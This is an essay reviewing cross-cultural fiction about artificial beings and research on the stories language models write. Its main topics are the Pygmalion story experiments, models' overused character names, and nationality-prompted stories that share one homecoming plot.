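The usual example of a friendly robot is the hero of Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, rejects him because he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. Another scientist rescues him, and he goes to school, gets a robot family and protects humans. He is a child and a classmate more than a servant. But humans in the series mistreat robots, and some of the robots fight back. Tezuka's earlier comic *Metropolis* (1949) also includes a robot revolt,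 and its artificial hero turns on humanity after learning that it is not human.

In China the history is much longer. Yan Wu's chapter in *Imagining AI* begins in the Spring and Autumn and Warring States periods, more than two thousand years ago. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman shows King Mu an artificial man that can sing and dance. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king wants to execute the craftsman, who quickly takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The delighted king marvels that human skill can match nature's. The danger comes from the king, and the tale is mainly about how close a craftsman can get to making a person.

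In Xia Jia's story *Tongtong's Summer* (2014), a robot looks after a girl's injured grandfather, and the girl discovers that a young man is operating it remotely. The grandfather later learns to operate a robot this way himself, and old people begin to visit and care for each other through machines. They end up more useful and less lonely, though the premise could easily have led to a story about obsolescence or alienation.

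The Bengali writer and film-maker Satyajit Ray, the subject of Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee's chapter, wrote several stories about robots. In *Anukul*, a man hires a robot servant on the condition that nobody hits it, because it will respond with an electric shock. A visiting uncle hits it and dies, and his money goes to the robot's employer. The robot kills a human, but it is acting on the terms of its employment rather than rebelling.

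African material often starts from different questions. Abeba Birhane's chapter on the algorithmic colonisation of Africa is about the power that some people have over others through machines. Rachel Adams writes about the ogbanje, a spirit child in the Igbo tradition of Nigeria who is born, dies young and returns to the same mother. The ogbanje is neither fully human nor wholly something else, which makes it the sort of middle term that Lévi-Strauss looked for.

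In Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, Okonkwo's daughter Ezinma is thought to be an ogbanje. GPT-4 could fill in Okonkwo's name in a passage from the novel, so its training data may well have included her story. But nothing in the novel connects an ogbanje with a machine, so a model is unlikely to mention one when asked for a story about AI. A tradition can therefore be present in the corpus without affecting how a model depicts AI. Some African and diaspora writers make the connection themselves. In *Mother of Invention* (2018), the Nigerian American writer Nnedi Okorafor describes a smart house that protects a pregnant woman from a deadly cloud of pollen.

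### AI as kin

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) offers the sharpest alternative to the usual oppositions. It uses Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to argue that people should treat AI as a relative. Lewis, Arista and colleagues insist that there is no single Indigenous view and that they do not speak for their communities.

Noelani Arista, who writes the Hawaiian part, criticizes the current view of AI as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' wealth and *mana* (power or prestige). She proposes the name *ʻĀIna*, a play on the Hawaiian word for land, because she thinks Hawaiians should treat AI as they treat whatever feeds and supports them.

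Archer Pechawis explains that the Plains Cree language classes everything as animate or inanimate. A record player is animate and a radio is not, while some toys become animate when a child plays with them. When he asked the Cree language keeper Keith Goulet whether AIs could be kin, Goulet first worked out how to address them. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". Pechawis fears AIs that work obediently for governments and corporations, guided by values that he says have encouraged genocide against Indigenous people and brought the world to the brink of environmental collapse. He says he isn't worried about a rogue Skynet.

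Suzanne Kite's Lakota section differs most from science fiction. In many films, a machine becomes conscious by itself, or an inventor gives it life as a god would. In Kite's account, humans cannot create spirits because spirits come from elsewhere, so she asks whether machines already contain them. Her grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors who know things and want to help. Computers are made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with AI includes one with the stones and the mines.

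The essay gives evidence that these ideas are not typical. When Pechawis raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin at a dinner with mostly Native friends from several nations, most opposed it, some vehemently. One called AI an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Goulet would accept an AI only conditionally, and thought many Cree people would refuse.

Lewis and colleagues also rely on oppositions, between kin and slave and between respect and control, as Lévi-Strauss would have expected. They differ from *The Terminator* in which terms they oppose and in believing that a machine can belong to a family without first proving that it thinks like a human.

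### Where the contrast breaks down

Plenty of Western fiction doesn't fit the four pairs. In *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a supercomputer built for the American military refuses to help win wars because it finds them illogical. It doesn't attack anyone either, but lectures on humanity's place in evolution and eventually stops speaking. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a society run by enormously intelligent machines called Minds, whose human fellow citizens live for pleasure and don't seem to suffer for it. The fear of obsolescence does appear, but as the opinion of one character, the hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), who hates the Culture for letting machines run things.

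Ursula K. Le Guin's *Always Coming Home* (1985) departs even further from the pattern. In a distant future, a worldwide network of computers called the City of Mind gathers knowledge for its own purposes. It shares information with people who ask and otherwise leaves them alone. Le Guin was American, and Vadjina names her among the writers of the genre whose plots he criticises.

Conversely, the plot that critics call Western also appears outside the West. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), a scientist builds a robot for the Indian army and gives it emotions. It falls in love with his girlfriend, he dismantles it, and a rival rebuilds it as a killer. It then builds an army of copies and terrorises the city until the scientist regains control. The film has the breakthrough, the chaos and the rescue, as well as the hope of dominance and the fear of an uprising. However, a court then orders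 the robot to be dismantled, and it takes itself apart while saying goodbye.

*Enthiran* may have borrowed its revolt partly from Hollywood, but defending the contrast on those grounds makes it harder to test. Anyone who discounts Western influence in the Indian examples must also discount foreign influence in the American ones. The word "robot" comes from a Czech play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out nearly all of humanity.

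"Western" is also a poor label for this tradition. *Imagining AI* includes chapters on France, Italy, Germany and Poland among its alternatives to the Hollywood picture. The subtitle of Anton Pervushin's chapter on Soviet science fiction contrasts "the Evil Robot and the Funny Robot" rather than salvation and ruin.

The idea that the Japanese love robots is disputed. Cave and colleagues lend it some support, noting that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. But *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2009) found a more mixed picture when it compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. Although the Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, tests of unconscious associations showed that both groups linked humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons.

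Government policy may also have contributed to Japan's image. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Wright (2022) mentions the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's argument that the Japanese government's vision of an AI future drew on sexist ideas in some science fiction. Official depictions of helpful robots are weak evidence of what ordinary Japanese people think or what Japanese novelists write.

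### Whether the pairs lie in the stories or in the coding

A critic who looks for pairs will probably find them, because almost any hope becomes a fear if one imagines it going wrong. Lévi-Strauss, who faced the same problem, introduced his four columns with "Let us suppose, for the sake of argument" and admitted that a specialist in Greek mythology might improve them. *Myth and Language*, a later critical study, objects that his procedure separates form from content and loses sight of how a myth works in its own language.

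Researchers who code science fiction differently also get different results. In work summarised by Wright, Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues consulted science fiction experts and classified fictional AIs by features such as human appearance, language ability and capacity to learn. They found four types, none of which is the opposite of another. Human-like AIs, which usually serve as metaphors for people, were the most common. The others were machines that cannot adapt, buddies that help people or extend their abilities, and infrastructure that runs facilities and connects humans with other systems.

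This doesn't refute Cave and Dihal, because the two groups coded different things. Osawa and colleagues coded what the AI is like, which can't show whether a hope turns into a fear, since the same buddy could appear in a story about gratification or one about alienation.

The best reply to the charge that the coding is arbitrary is that in some plots the opposition is obvious. Nobody needs a theory to see that the people in *With Folded Hands* wanted ease and ended up useless, or that the scientist in *Enthiran* built a weapon that turned on him. Lévi-Strauss also set standards for a good analysis, such as explaining a lot with few assumptions and making it possible to reconstruct the whole from a fragment. A pair of opposites would meet the second standard if it let a reader predict the end of a story from its beginning.

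That reply works for individual stories but not for a whole tradition. Coders who know the four pairs can fit *Golem XIV* under dominance and uprising by calling its refusal a mild rebellion, and *Always Coming Home* under some failed hope. If every story that fits poorly is treated as a variant, no story can be evidence against the scheme. It would be fairer to have coders who don't know the pairs record each story's hopes and fears separately, and then to check whether the predicted pairs occur together more often than by chance.

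### A difference in frequency

These examples contradict the claim that Western and non-Western writers tell different kinds of story about AI. Robots revolt in Tamil and Japanese works, and in some American and British novels humans and machines live side by side without a struggle for control. AI also appears as family in Western fiction, as in Isaac Asimov's *Robbie* (1940), about a girl who loves her robot nursemaid. There may still be a narrower difference in kind in Kite's account, where a machine's spirit comes neither from its maker nor from its own intelligence. But this is a difference in beliefs about what exists, which Lewis and colleagues present in an essay, and it is little evidence of what most Lakota writers would put in a story.

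A difference in frequency is much more plausible. Stories about control, revolt and rescue may make up a larger share of AI fiction in English than in some other traditions. The scholarship reviewed here doesn't establish this, because no study applied the same coding to comparable samples from several traditions. Cave and Dihal had no non-Western comparison group, and *Imagining AI* covers works that its contributors chose to illustrate their regions.

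A difference in how often a plot appears could be enough to change what a language model writes by default. Suppose 60 per cent of the AI stories in one tradition contain a revolt, and 40 per cent in another. Readers of either tradition would know stories with and without a revolt well. If training sharpened these proportions with γ = 3 in the formula given earlier, a model trained on the first tradition would write a revolt 77 per cent of the time, and one trained on the second would do so 23 per cent of the time.

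## How GPT models wrote the creation of an artificial human

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion carves a woman from ivory and falls in love with her, and she comes to life. Beguš based the two prompts in her story experiment on this plot. In the first, quoted at the start, a person makes an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the second, someone other than the maker falls in love with it. She compared stories written by American crowdworkers with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later with those of Meta's Llama 3 70B. All three models are long out of date, so her results show how models wrote in 2023 and 2024, though some of the habits have lasted.

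### Who wrote the stories

On 11 June 2019, 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, wrote one story each, half for each of the two prompts. All were from the United States and spoke English as their first language, and 72.8 per cent were white. Beguš asked them for 150 to 500 words, then had them answer about 30 questions on their characters and influences. Eight wrote reflections on the topic instead of fiction, and 11 mixed in material from websites.

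On 17 March 2023, each GPT model wrote 20 stories per prompt on its default settings, for a total of 80. Llama 3 wrote another 50 in May 2024, ten of them on altered settings.

The people wrote their stories four years before the models did, too early for a chatbot to have helped. By 2023, according to research that Beguš cites, between a third and a half of the site's workers used language models for their tasks, so repeating the survey today would probably produce many stories written partly by machine. But the four-year gap may also account for some of the differences between the human and model stories.

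Beguš told Pohl, who wrote for the University of California about her work, that fiction offers a way to see the shared narratives and symbols that machines have inherited from people. The experiment tests how much of this material appears when a model is given little more than a plot.

### The scientist in the nameless city

One of GPT-4's stories begins "Once upon a time" in a bustling city between the mountains and the sea. An inventor called Dr Elara Morgan builds Aria as a personal assistant, falls in love with her and worries about the ethics. A man called Mr Grayson wants the technology for a powerful organisation, and when Morgan refuses, he threatens to expose the affair. The couple find out that the organisation plans an army of obedient humanoids, and they defeat it. Morgan becomes a hero, Aria becomes a symbol of peaceful coexistence, and the story ends with the moral that love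 knows no boundaries.

All of GPT-4's stories followed roughly the same order, from introducing a brilliant inventor to a closing moral, and GPT-3.5's stories hardly differed from one another. The setting was usually an invented futuristic place, such as "the vibrant city of Elysia". Nearly every story presented the romance with the artificial human favorably, and most presented it as a sign of social progress. Some human-written stories also ended happily for the couple, but in others the creation leaves, breaks down, kills its maker or is destroyed by its maker.

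The story about Dr Morgan has the breakthrough, danger and rescue that Vadjina considers typically American. But the danger comes from other people, and the machine helps end it. Models that could fill in a missing name from the script of *The Terminator* still wrote mostly about machines that deserve acceptance.

In all 330 of the human and GPT stories, the artificial human was created through science or technology, although Pygmalion was an artist. This may reflect a century of science fiction, or the words "artificial human", which suggest science more than art. Beguš did not test a wording that would separate the two explanations.

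The GPT models rarely gave any reason for creating an artificial human except scientific ambition. The human writers gave the characters who made or loved one more reasons for wanting such a companion. Loneliness was a theme in 25 of their stories and grief in 11. In one, a man called Robert spends seven years telling an android, Sarah, about his past. When he dies in his sleep, she calls the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down. His son's family then renames her Judith and makes her their nanny. In another, a woman builds the perfect man and a man builds the perfect woman, and the two creations meet while shopping and leave together.

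Beguš did not count the machines' motives, so they are harder to compare. In the passages she quotes from later models, the machine tends to want some human experience. An artificial woman called Ava asks her maker what it feels like to love someone, and Echo, in a Llama story, asks to go for a walk to feel the sun on its synthetic skin. The creations in the crowdworkers' stories sometimes have more practical aims. When the maker of one called Eve runs into her on a date, she instantly passes him off as her brother.

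### More women as makers

Beguš reports a female creator in 25 per cent of the GPT stories and just over 10 per cent of the human ones. Same-sex couples appeared in 12.5 per cent of the GPT stories and 7.3 per cent of the human ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few stories. Both GPT figures average two models that behaved very differently. The table shows percentages of stories. The models' percentages are calculated from her counts and cover 40 stories per model, excluding ten that Llama wrote with altered settings.

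| | Crowdworkers, 2019 | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | Llama 3 70B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female creator | 10.8 | 5 | 52.5 | 65 |
| Male artificial human | 26.8 | 7.5 | 45 | 0 |
| Same-sex couple | 7.3 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 |

The counts for the two GPT models add up to 23 female creators in 80 stories, or 29 per cent, slightly more than the total Beguš gives.

GPT-3.5 kept to the neutral wording of the prompts in 24 of its 40 stories, giving no character a gender. When it did assign genders, it usually made the creator male and the creation female. GPT-4 made slightly more than half of its creators women and wrote all ten of the same-sex couples, eight of them for the second prompt. Beguš assumes that further training had made GPT-4 more egalitarian. This is plausible, because literature has very few women in Pygmalion's role, but she had no base model to compare it with. If she is right,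 post-training moved the model's default away from the literary tradition in its training data.

Llama departed further from tradition in the gender of its creators but stayed closer to it for the other characters. None of its 40 stories had a male creator, a male artificial human or a female lover. Typically a woman built a female or genderless being, and under the second prompt a man or a character of unstated gender fell in love with it.

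The GPT models also described male and female creations differently. They mentioned beauty 19 times for female creations and three times for male ones. They mentioned intelligence 21 times for each group, but there were fewer male creations, so they mentioned it more often per male creation.

Later studies have found a similar mixture in stories about ordinary people. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites work by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories over-represented women in stereotypically female jobs and in some stereotypically male ones. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models each wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. A program then inferred the main character's gender from the name, so a model that calls nearly every expert Elena will appear to favour women in every profession, whether or not anyone trained it to do so.

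### What the comparison can establish

Beguš concludes that the Pygmalion myth is deeply embedded in the imagination of both people and language models. The experiment can't show this, because the prompts specify the love affair. Testing whether models use the myth by default would require asking only for a story about an artificial human and counting how often a love affair appears.

The experiment also cannot compare cultures, since every human writer was American and every prompt was in English. If GPT-4 wrote fewer lonely men than the crowdworkers did, that shows only how it differed from a group of Americans in 2019. How it would compare with writers in Lagos or Seoul is unknown. The Americans did draw on some stories from other countries. They most often named *Her* (10 people), *Ex Machina* (8) and *Frankenstein* (6) as influences, but one took his plot from a Buddhist tale about two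 monks, another borrowed names from *Enthiran*, and a third mentioned a Korean television drama. Beguš's 2025 book, *Artificial Humanities*, adds Slavic examples of the Pygmalion story, which broadens the literary comparison but not the experimental one.

The comparison does show that the models' stories were much more alike than those of the crowdworkers, who were amateurs, some of them not very good. But even this conclusion depends on Beguš's prompts, which she wrote for people. She admits that generic prompts tend to get generic stories from a model. When she told GPT-4 that it was a fiction writer and raised its temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often, it wrote about a geneticist named Leon Schwarz whom the public accuses of playing God. Another researcher, Christoph Heilig, used a customised GPT-4 and more elaborate prompts, and got a story about an engineer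 in a village kitchen who tests her android with a slice of warm bread. GPT-4 therefore wrote about the nameless city when the prompt was bare, but could write other stories when prompted differently.

The two prompts differed only slightly in wording, but both people and models wrote the artificial human as female more often under the first. In Beguš's statistical model, the odds of a female creation under the second prompt were about 40 per cent of those under the first.

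The 80 stories were not fully independent. Beguš generated half of them one after another in the same browser window, and in one case GPT-4 continued its previous story, bringing back a love triangle with a new character. This matters for rare features, where one story can noticeably change a percentage.

Nobody appears to have published a full rerun with models from 2025 or 2026. Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024 and found more dialogue, more detailed characters and some stories that began in the middle of the action. One story was set in a real place, San Francisco, where a Dr Clara Weston builds an artificial human named Elias.

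### Ava, Victor and Elara

GPT-3.5 called the artificial human Ava in ten of its 20 stories for the first prompt and called her maker or lover Alex in seven. Ava is the robot in *Ex Machina*, a film by Alex Garland. Victor, a common name for the maker, is Frankenstein's first name. Beguš also suggests that the aviator Amelia Earhart influenced the naming of the many inventors called Amelia.

Some of these links are stronger than others. Ava was among the most popular names for American girls at the time, and Alex suits a model that avoids giving its characters a gender. If the name Ava does come from *Ex Machina*, GPT-3.5 learned it without adopting the film's view of AI. The film's Ava kills her maker and escapes, while GPT-3.5's stories mostly celebrate the romance.

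Elara, the inventor's name in the story about Mr Grayson, has since become known as a name that language models overuse. Hamilton and Mimno found it in 13.1 per cent of their 20,000 stories, after Elias (26.5 per cent) and Mara (16.7 per cent). It appeared 1,221 times per million words in the models' stories and almost never in contemporary novels. In OLMo 3's training data, it appeared about once per million words in the fiction used for pretraining and 108 times per million in the fiction used for post-training, so post-training is a likelier source of the habit than Western fiction. GPT-4 probably did not get its Dr Elara Morgan from other models' stories through pretraining, because OpenAI reportedly trained it on text from before September 2021, when chatbots had written very little of the web.

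Users who ask for science fiction often get the fuller name Elara Voss. According to the newsletter Read Max, no book published before 2023 has a character with that name. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) recounts guesses about its origin, including Lilian Voss from the game *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne from a *Star Wars* game. Nobody has tested these guesses, but if they are right, models combined parts of names from Western fantasy and science fiction into one that no Western author had used.

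Brzozowski and Chung asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each kind of request, and found that each family tended to repeat different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93 per cent of cases. A Claude model from May 2025 used Elena Vasquez in 66 per cent of its biographies of single experts, but newer versions of Claude used the name less, down to 6 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 10 per cent for Opus 4.7. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression, but they infer this from the outputs alone, and a different mix of training data could have had the same effect.

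Changing the character's job also changes the name. In *AI Names*, Voss noticed that Claude kept using his surname and asked it 100 times to name a spaceship pilot in a novel. It answered Kira Voss 31 times and Kira Vance 19 times.

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. Letting the models reason before answering made no difference.

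Nearly all these names belong to human characters, because that is what the researchers asked for or counted. There is little evidence about the machines themselves. Llama called its artificial humans Ada, Aria, Eve and Echo, and GPT-4 also used Ada, Aria and Ava, so short names full of vowels were common in 2023 and 2024. There seem to be no large counts of the names, bodies and motives that the newest models give to AI characters.

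For TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, the journalist Becca Caddy informally tested how chatbots describe themselves by asking all four to list the three fictional AIs they most resembled. Their first answers focused on interfaces and physical form, so she told them to consider personality and values instead. ChatGPT and Claude then chose the same three in different orders: GERTY from the film *Moon*, a Mind from Banks's Culture novels and Data from *Star Trek*. Gemini put the *Star Trek* ship's computer first, and Grok chose JARVIS from the Marvel films. The twelve answers contained six characters, all from British or American works and all broadly helpful. The result is anecdotal, since Caddy asked in English and only once or twice, and she warns that chatbots have no reliable access to what shaped them.

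### Whether an unnamed place is neutral

None of the 80 GPT stories mentioned race, ethnicity or a national culture, and Beguš calls their settings "bare of any cultural aspects". Readers could take such a setting as neutral, since it could be anywhere, or as Western, since American and British writers often take their own culture for granted and leave it unnamed.

GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions support the neutral reading. In one story, Dr Aria Whitley builds an artificial man, Leo, and a woman named Isla falls in love with him. When Beguš asked about race in the same chat, GPT-4 gave Isla an Irish mother and a Japanese father. When she pasted the story into a new chat, it replied that the text did not specify any race and that the author or reader could imagine one. When she told it that it had written the story, it suggested that Isla might be Latina. The story evidently leaves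 Isla's ancestry open, and the model invents one when asked.

The vagueness may also be a habit of style that has little to do with culture. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 stories per model in English and German with human fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. The human fiction mainly showed characters acting on their surroundings, while the models' stories gave more weight to atmosphere and feeling. A writer who describes the mood of a city more than what people do there will leave out much of what identifies it. Some of this difference may reflect the age of the books. A style that is vague about everything can also still favour one culture in the details it does include.

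The characters' names and looks are the main evidence for a Western default. The GPT characters have surnames such as Morgan, Grayson, Winters, Whitley and Hart. Beguš found only four descriptions of an artificial human's appearance: two women with auburn hair, one woman with golden hair, and a man with dark hair and green eyes. The sample is tiny, but all four descriptions fit features that are more common in Dublin than in Lagos or Seoul.

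The crowdworkers' questionnaires show that most writers imagined white characters even when their stories gave no sign of race. Very few of the stories mentioned a physical feature or anything cultural, such as a Russian accent. But when Beguš asked about race afterwards, the writers identified 75.2 per cent of the human makers and lovers and 62.4 per cent of the artificial humans as white. One writer reported not imagining any race. The writers' own race was a poor predictor of their characters' race, so they were not simply picturing themselves.

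A model has no such picture to report, so the questionnaires don't show what GPT-4 "meant". They suggest how American readers might fill in what the stories leave out, and readers elsewhere might fill it in differently. Nobody asked readers where they thought the stories took place.

For the GPT stories of 2023, the Western reading is the better supported of the two, at least for the characters. Their names and physical descriptions mostly suggest Britain, Ireland and America, though the English prompts may also account for some of the surnames. The settings name no culture, and almost the only evidence about place is a later story set in San Francisco.

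Newer stock names make the question harder. Llama already had a Dr Rachel Kim and a Dr Liam Chen, and Claude's favourite experts were Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and, in some versions, Amara Okafor. The surnames are Korean, Chinese, Spanish and Nigerian, so by a count of surnames these models would look much less Western than GPT-4 did in 2023. Yet one would expect the same mixture in the cast of an American hospital drama. The name Elara Voss belongs to no country in particular. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) also shows that stories can reflect a culture without naming it, since those by GPT-4o mini express clichés of national identity without mentioning the nation.

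The result can therefore depend on how an auditor treats unmarked stories. Suppose 39 of 40 stories take place in a nameless city and one in San Francisco. The United States accounts for 100 per cent of the settings if the auditor counts only named places, but for 2.5 per cent, less than its share of the world's population, if the auditor counts all 40 stories.

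## Stories generated for 236 countries

Beguš named no country in her prompts, and GPT-4 mostly set its stories in invented places. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers of the University of Bergen in Norway included a nationality in their prompt, varied it, and looked for what stayed the same in the stories. Their prompt did not mention AI, but the results are relevant to whether a model adapts its plots to a culture or only the scenery.

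### Fifty stories per nationality

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers gave gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality for each country. They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, and a month later added 50 with no nationality in the prompt. The stories contain almost 20 million words, about as many as 200 novels.

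The researchers used software to count words across the whole collection. They read the American, Norwegian, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely and sampled those of many other countries, where they found that the same material recurred after about ten stories from a country. Their claim that nearly all the stories share a plot is therefore based on reading part of the collection, and they do not give a figure for how many stories follow that plot.

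### Going home to save the town

In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful city life and returns to her small hometown. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her about the town's problem, which may be that people are moving away or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are "The Last Train Home".

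The Norwegian stories set these events in a village by a fjord or a mountain and usually add a spirit. A young woman called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin goes into the forest, often because of an old map or a tale her grandmother told. A guardian there warns her that something has upset the balance with nature. She restores the balance by bringing the villagers together or by coming to terms with herself. Twenty of the 50 stories have the title "The Whispering Pines".

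In one Ghanaian story, the elders have grown tired and the young people care more about their phones and the city than about tradition. The main character organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In some of the Indian stories, the main character instead wants to leave the village to get an education, though many of these characters come back.

The plot fits the Israeli and Palestinian stories least well, since a festival can't end a military conflict. Both sets use olive trees as their main symbol. In most of the Israeli stories, the main character has one Jewish and one Arab parent or makes friends with an Arab neighbour. The opponents are vague, such as masked vandals or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. Festivals, shared artworks and storytelling win over the hostile locals.

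The Palestinian stories show the conflict more openly. In one, Amal and her grandmother are picking olives when Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men. The village protests, plants olive trees and holds a festival, but the soldiers return and the story ends without a resolution. Even so, words such as "gun" and "kill" do not appear in the Palestinian stories, and "war" is rare.

Rettberg and Wigers generated 50 stories without a nationality to see the model's default story, but they don't describe what they found. This is a serious gap, because these are the only stories in which the model had to choose the country. If these stories are also about going home to revive a festival, then gpt-4o-mini tends to write that plot whether or not the prompt names a nationality. If they are about lighthouse keepers, like many of the stories Hamilton and Mimno got from bare prompts, then naming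 a nationality probably contributed a lot to the festival plot. The stories are in the public dataset, so anyone can check.

### Local symbols and a shared plot

The fjords, olive trees and old trains are surface symbols, details a writer could swap without changing the plot. The plot is what the characters want, what stands in their way and how the story ends. If Freya became Ama and the guardian spirit became a village elder, the Norwegian story would need few other changes to pass for the Ghanaian one.

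Rettberg and Wigers draw on Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 reduced Russian folktales to a sequence of standard events and gave each event a symbol, so he could write a whole tale as a formula. Propp kept the events in the order they were told, whereas Lévi-Strauss sorted the events of a myth into columns by meaning. In a notation like Propp's, many of the American and Ghanaian stories would have nearly the same formula, in which a community loses touch with its past, someone organises an event, and the community recovers.

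The surface symbols are not always accurate. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the model depicts most countries as an outsider would. For illustration, a model trained mostly on American text might connect fjords with cruises and the film *Frozen*, while one trained on a local newspaper might connect them with ferries and fishing. They did not measure either association.

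A plot can also carry a culture's values without any local scenery. In a University of Bergen article, Rettberg gives the example of a Norwegian children's classic set in Cardamom Town, where the townspeople catch three robbers, treat them kindly and find them useful work. She argues that the story supports the Norwegian criminal justice system's emphasis on rehabilitation over punishment, and contrasts it with Disney films that punish their villains. By this standard, a story set among fjords could still lack Norwegian values.

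### Whether the plot is American

Rettberg and Wigers trace the shared plot to largely American training text. They point to self-published romance novels and to films from the Hallmark Channel, an American broadcaster known for sentimental romances. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40 per cent had a main character who returns to the small town where she grew up.

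The resemblance to Hallmark films is striking, but those films are love stories and the generated stories contain almost no romance. If gpt-4o-mini learned the plot from this genre, one would expect its stories to include romance too, unless later training removed it.

Finding one plot in every country shows that the model's stories lack variety, but not that the plot is American, because people elsewhere also tell stories about going home. In the Hindi film *Swades* (2004), an Indian engineer at NASA visits his old nanny's village, gets the villagers to build a small hydroelectric plant, and eventually moves back to India.

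To establish where the plot comes from, researchers would need to count how often it appears in comparable human stories from many countries. The closest Rettberg and Wigers come to this is a contrast with the Norwegian folktales about Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", who leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never considers going back. But folktales collected in the nineteenth century are an odd match for modern television films. In plenty of old American stories, the hero also leaves home for good, and recent Norwegian television may well include homecomings.

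### What else could have produced it

The nationality in the prompt is a likely cause of the emphasis on heritage. A writer asked for "a Ghanaian story" needs to make it recognisably Ghanaian, and traditional dances are an easy way to do so. A novelist in Accra who just wants to write a story doesn't have to show that it is Ghanaian.

The word "potential" may matter too. Rettberg and Wigers added it because, in early tests, the model often summarised existing novels without it. They date those tests to 2023, before OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini, so an older model must have produced the summaries. When they later left the word out, the stories were usually in the language of each country, and they wanted English ones, which were easier to analyse. Since the word can affect a story's language, it could also affect the plot.

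Even with "potential" in the prompt, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were written in those languages, so the existing collection can be used to partly check whether the plot depends on writing in English.

Post-training could explain the missing romance and the mild conflicts. Developers train assistants to refuse requests involving harassment, extremism or self-harm, and Rettberg and Wigers point out that many novels and films deal with these subjects. They think the blandness of the Israeli and Palestinian stories probably comes from both deliberate filtering and the way a model averages its training text.

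Their description of this training is partly wrong, however. They count gpt-4o-mini among OpenAI's o-series, whose models learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, but it is a smaller version of GPT-4o. This mistake does not undermine their argument, because gpt-4o-mini also went through post-training. Comparing it with its base model would show how much difference post-training made, but OpenAI has not released the base model.

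The results also come from one small model. Escouflaire (2026) used a design that could separate several of these causes. For *CroCoSyn*, two small models, one American and one French, wrote 25,920 film synopses in English and French. The prompts varied the imagined scriptwriter's nationality, the genre, the period and several other features, and used every combination equally often. Researchers can therefore compare synopses whose prompts differ only in nationality and see whether the plots differ too. Escouflaire's first results concern only gender, such as the models' tendency to make detectives male and journalists female. The collection also can't show which genre the models would choose by themselves, because every prompt sets the genre.

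Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether their prompt caused the similarity. The July 2025 version of their paper was awaiting peer review, and the University of Bergen's page for *AI Stories*, Rettberg's five-year research project, now dates the paper 2026. On CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Rettberg hypothesizes that dominant stories in the training data structure a model's output. The project's researchers plan to test this by training models on specific kinds of narrative, which would provide much stronger evidence than counting more generated stories.

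### One folktale and its nine Norwegian versions

A later paper from the project, *“The Sweetheart in the Forest” and the Synthetic Storytellers* (Refsum, 2025), compares AI-generated stories with human ones more directly. It studies a tale about a young woman who visits her fiancé's house, hides, and sees him murder another woman. She escapes with the victim's severed finger and later uses it to expose him. Refsum compares the nine Norwegian versions that folklorists have recorded with 32 tales that ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude wrote in September 2025 in response to Norwegian prompts.

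In every recorded Norwegian version the murderer's house is splendid, which makes the warnings to the young woman more disturbing. When the chatbots described the house, they made it dark, derelict or dirty in all but two cases, like the house in the Brothers Grimm's German version. They also made the young woman dislike her fiancé, as the Grimms did, and tended to use the Grimms' cannibalism rather than the sexual threat that Refsum finds in the Norwegian tale. The Norwegian elements in the results were mostly props, such as cured meat and a barn.

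Here the chatbots replaced much of a Norwegian plot with a German one. Refsum thinks the Grimm version dominates the training text because English-speaking countries have used the Grimms' tales in education for generations. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 was most accurate about novels often quoted on the web. If so, a model defaults to the most famous version of a story, whether or not it is American.

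However, one of Refsum's two prompts named the tale only by its number in the international folktale index, ATU 955. The index calls this type "The Robber Bridegroom", which is also the Grimms' title, so the prompt may itself have led the chatbots to Germany.

The other prompt gave the Norwegian title, and very few of the tales resembled the original. Several borrowed from two of Norway's best-loved folktales, in which a young woman searches for a man turned into a polar bear by a curse. The chatbots could evidently draw on Norwegian plots when a request for a folktale called for them.

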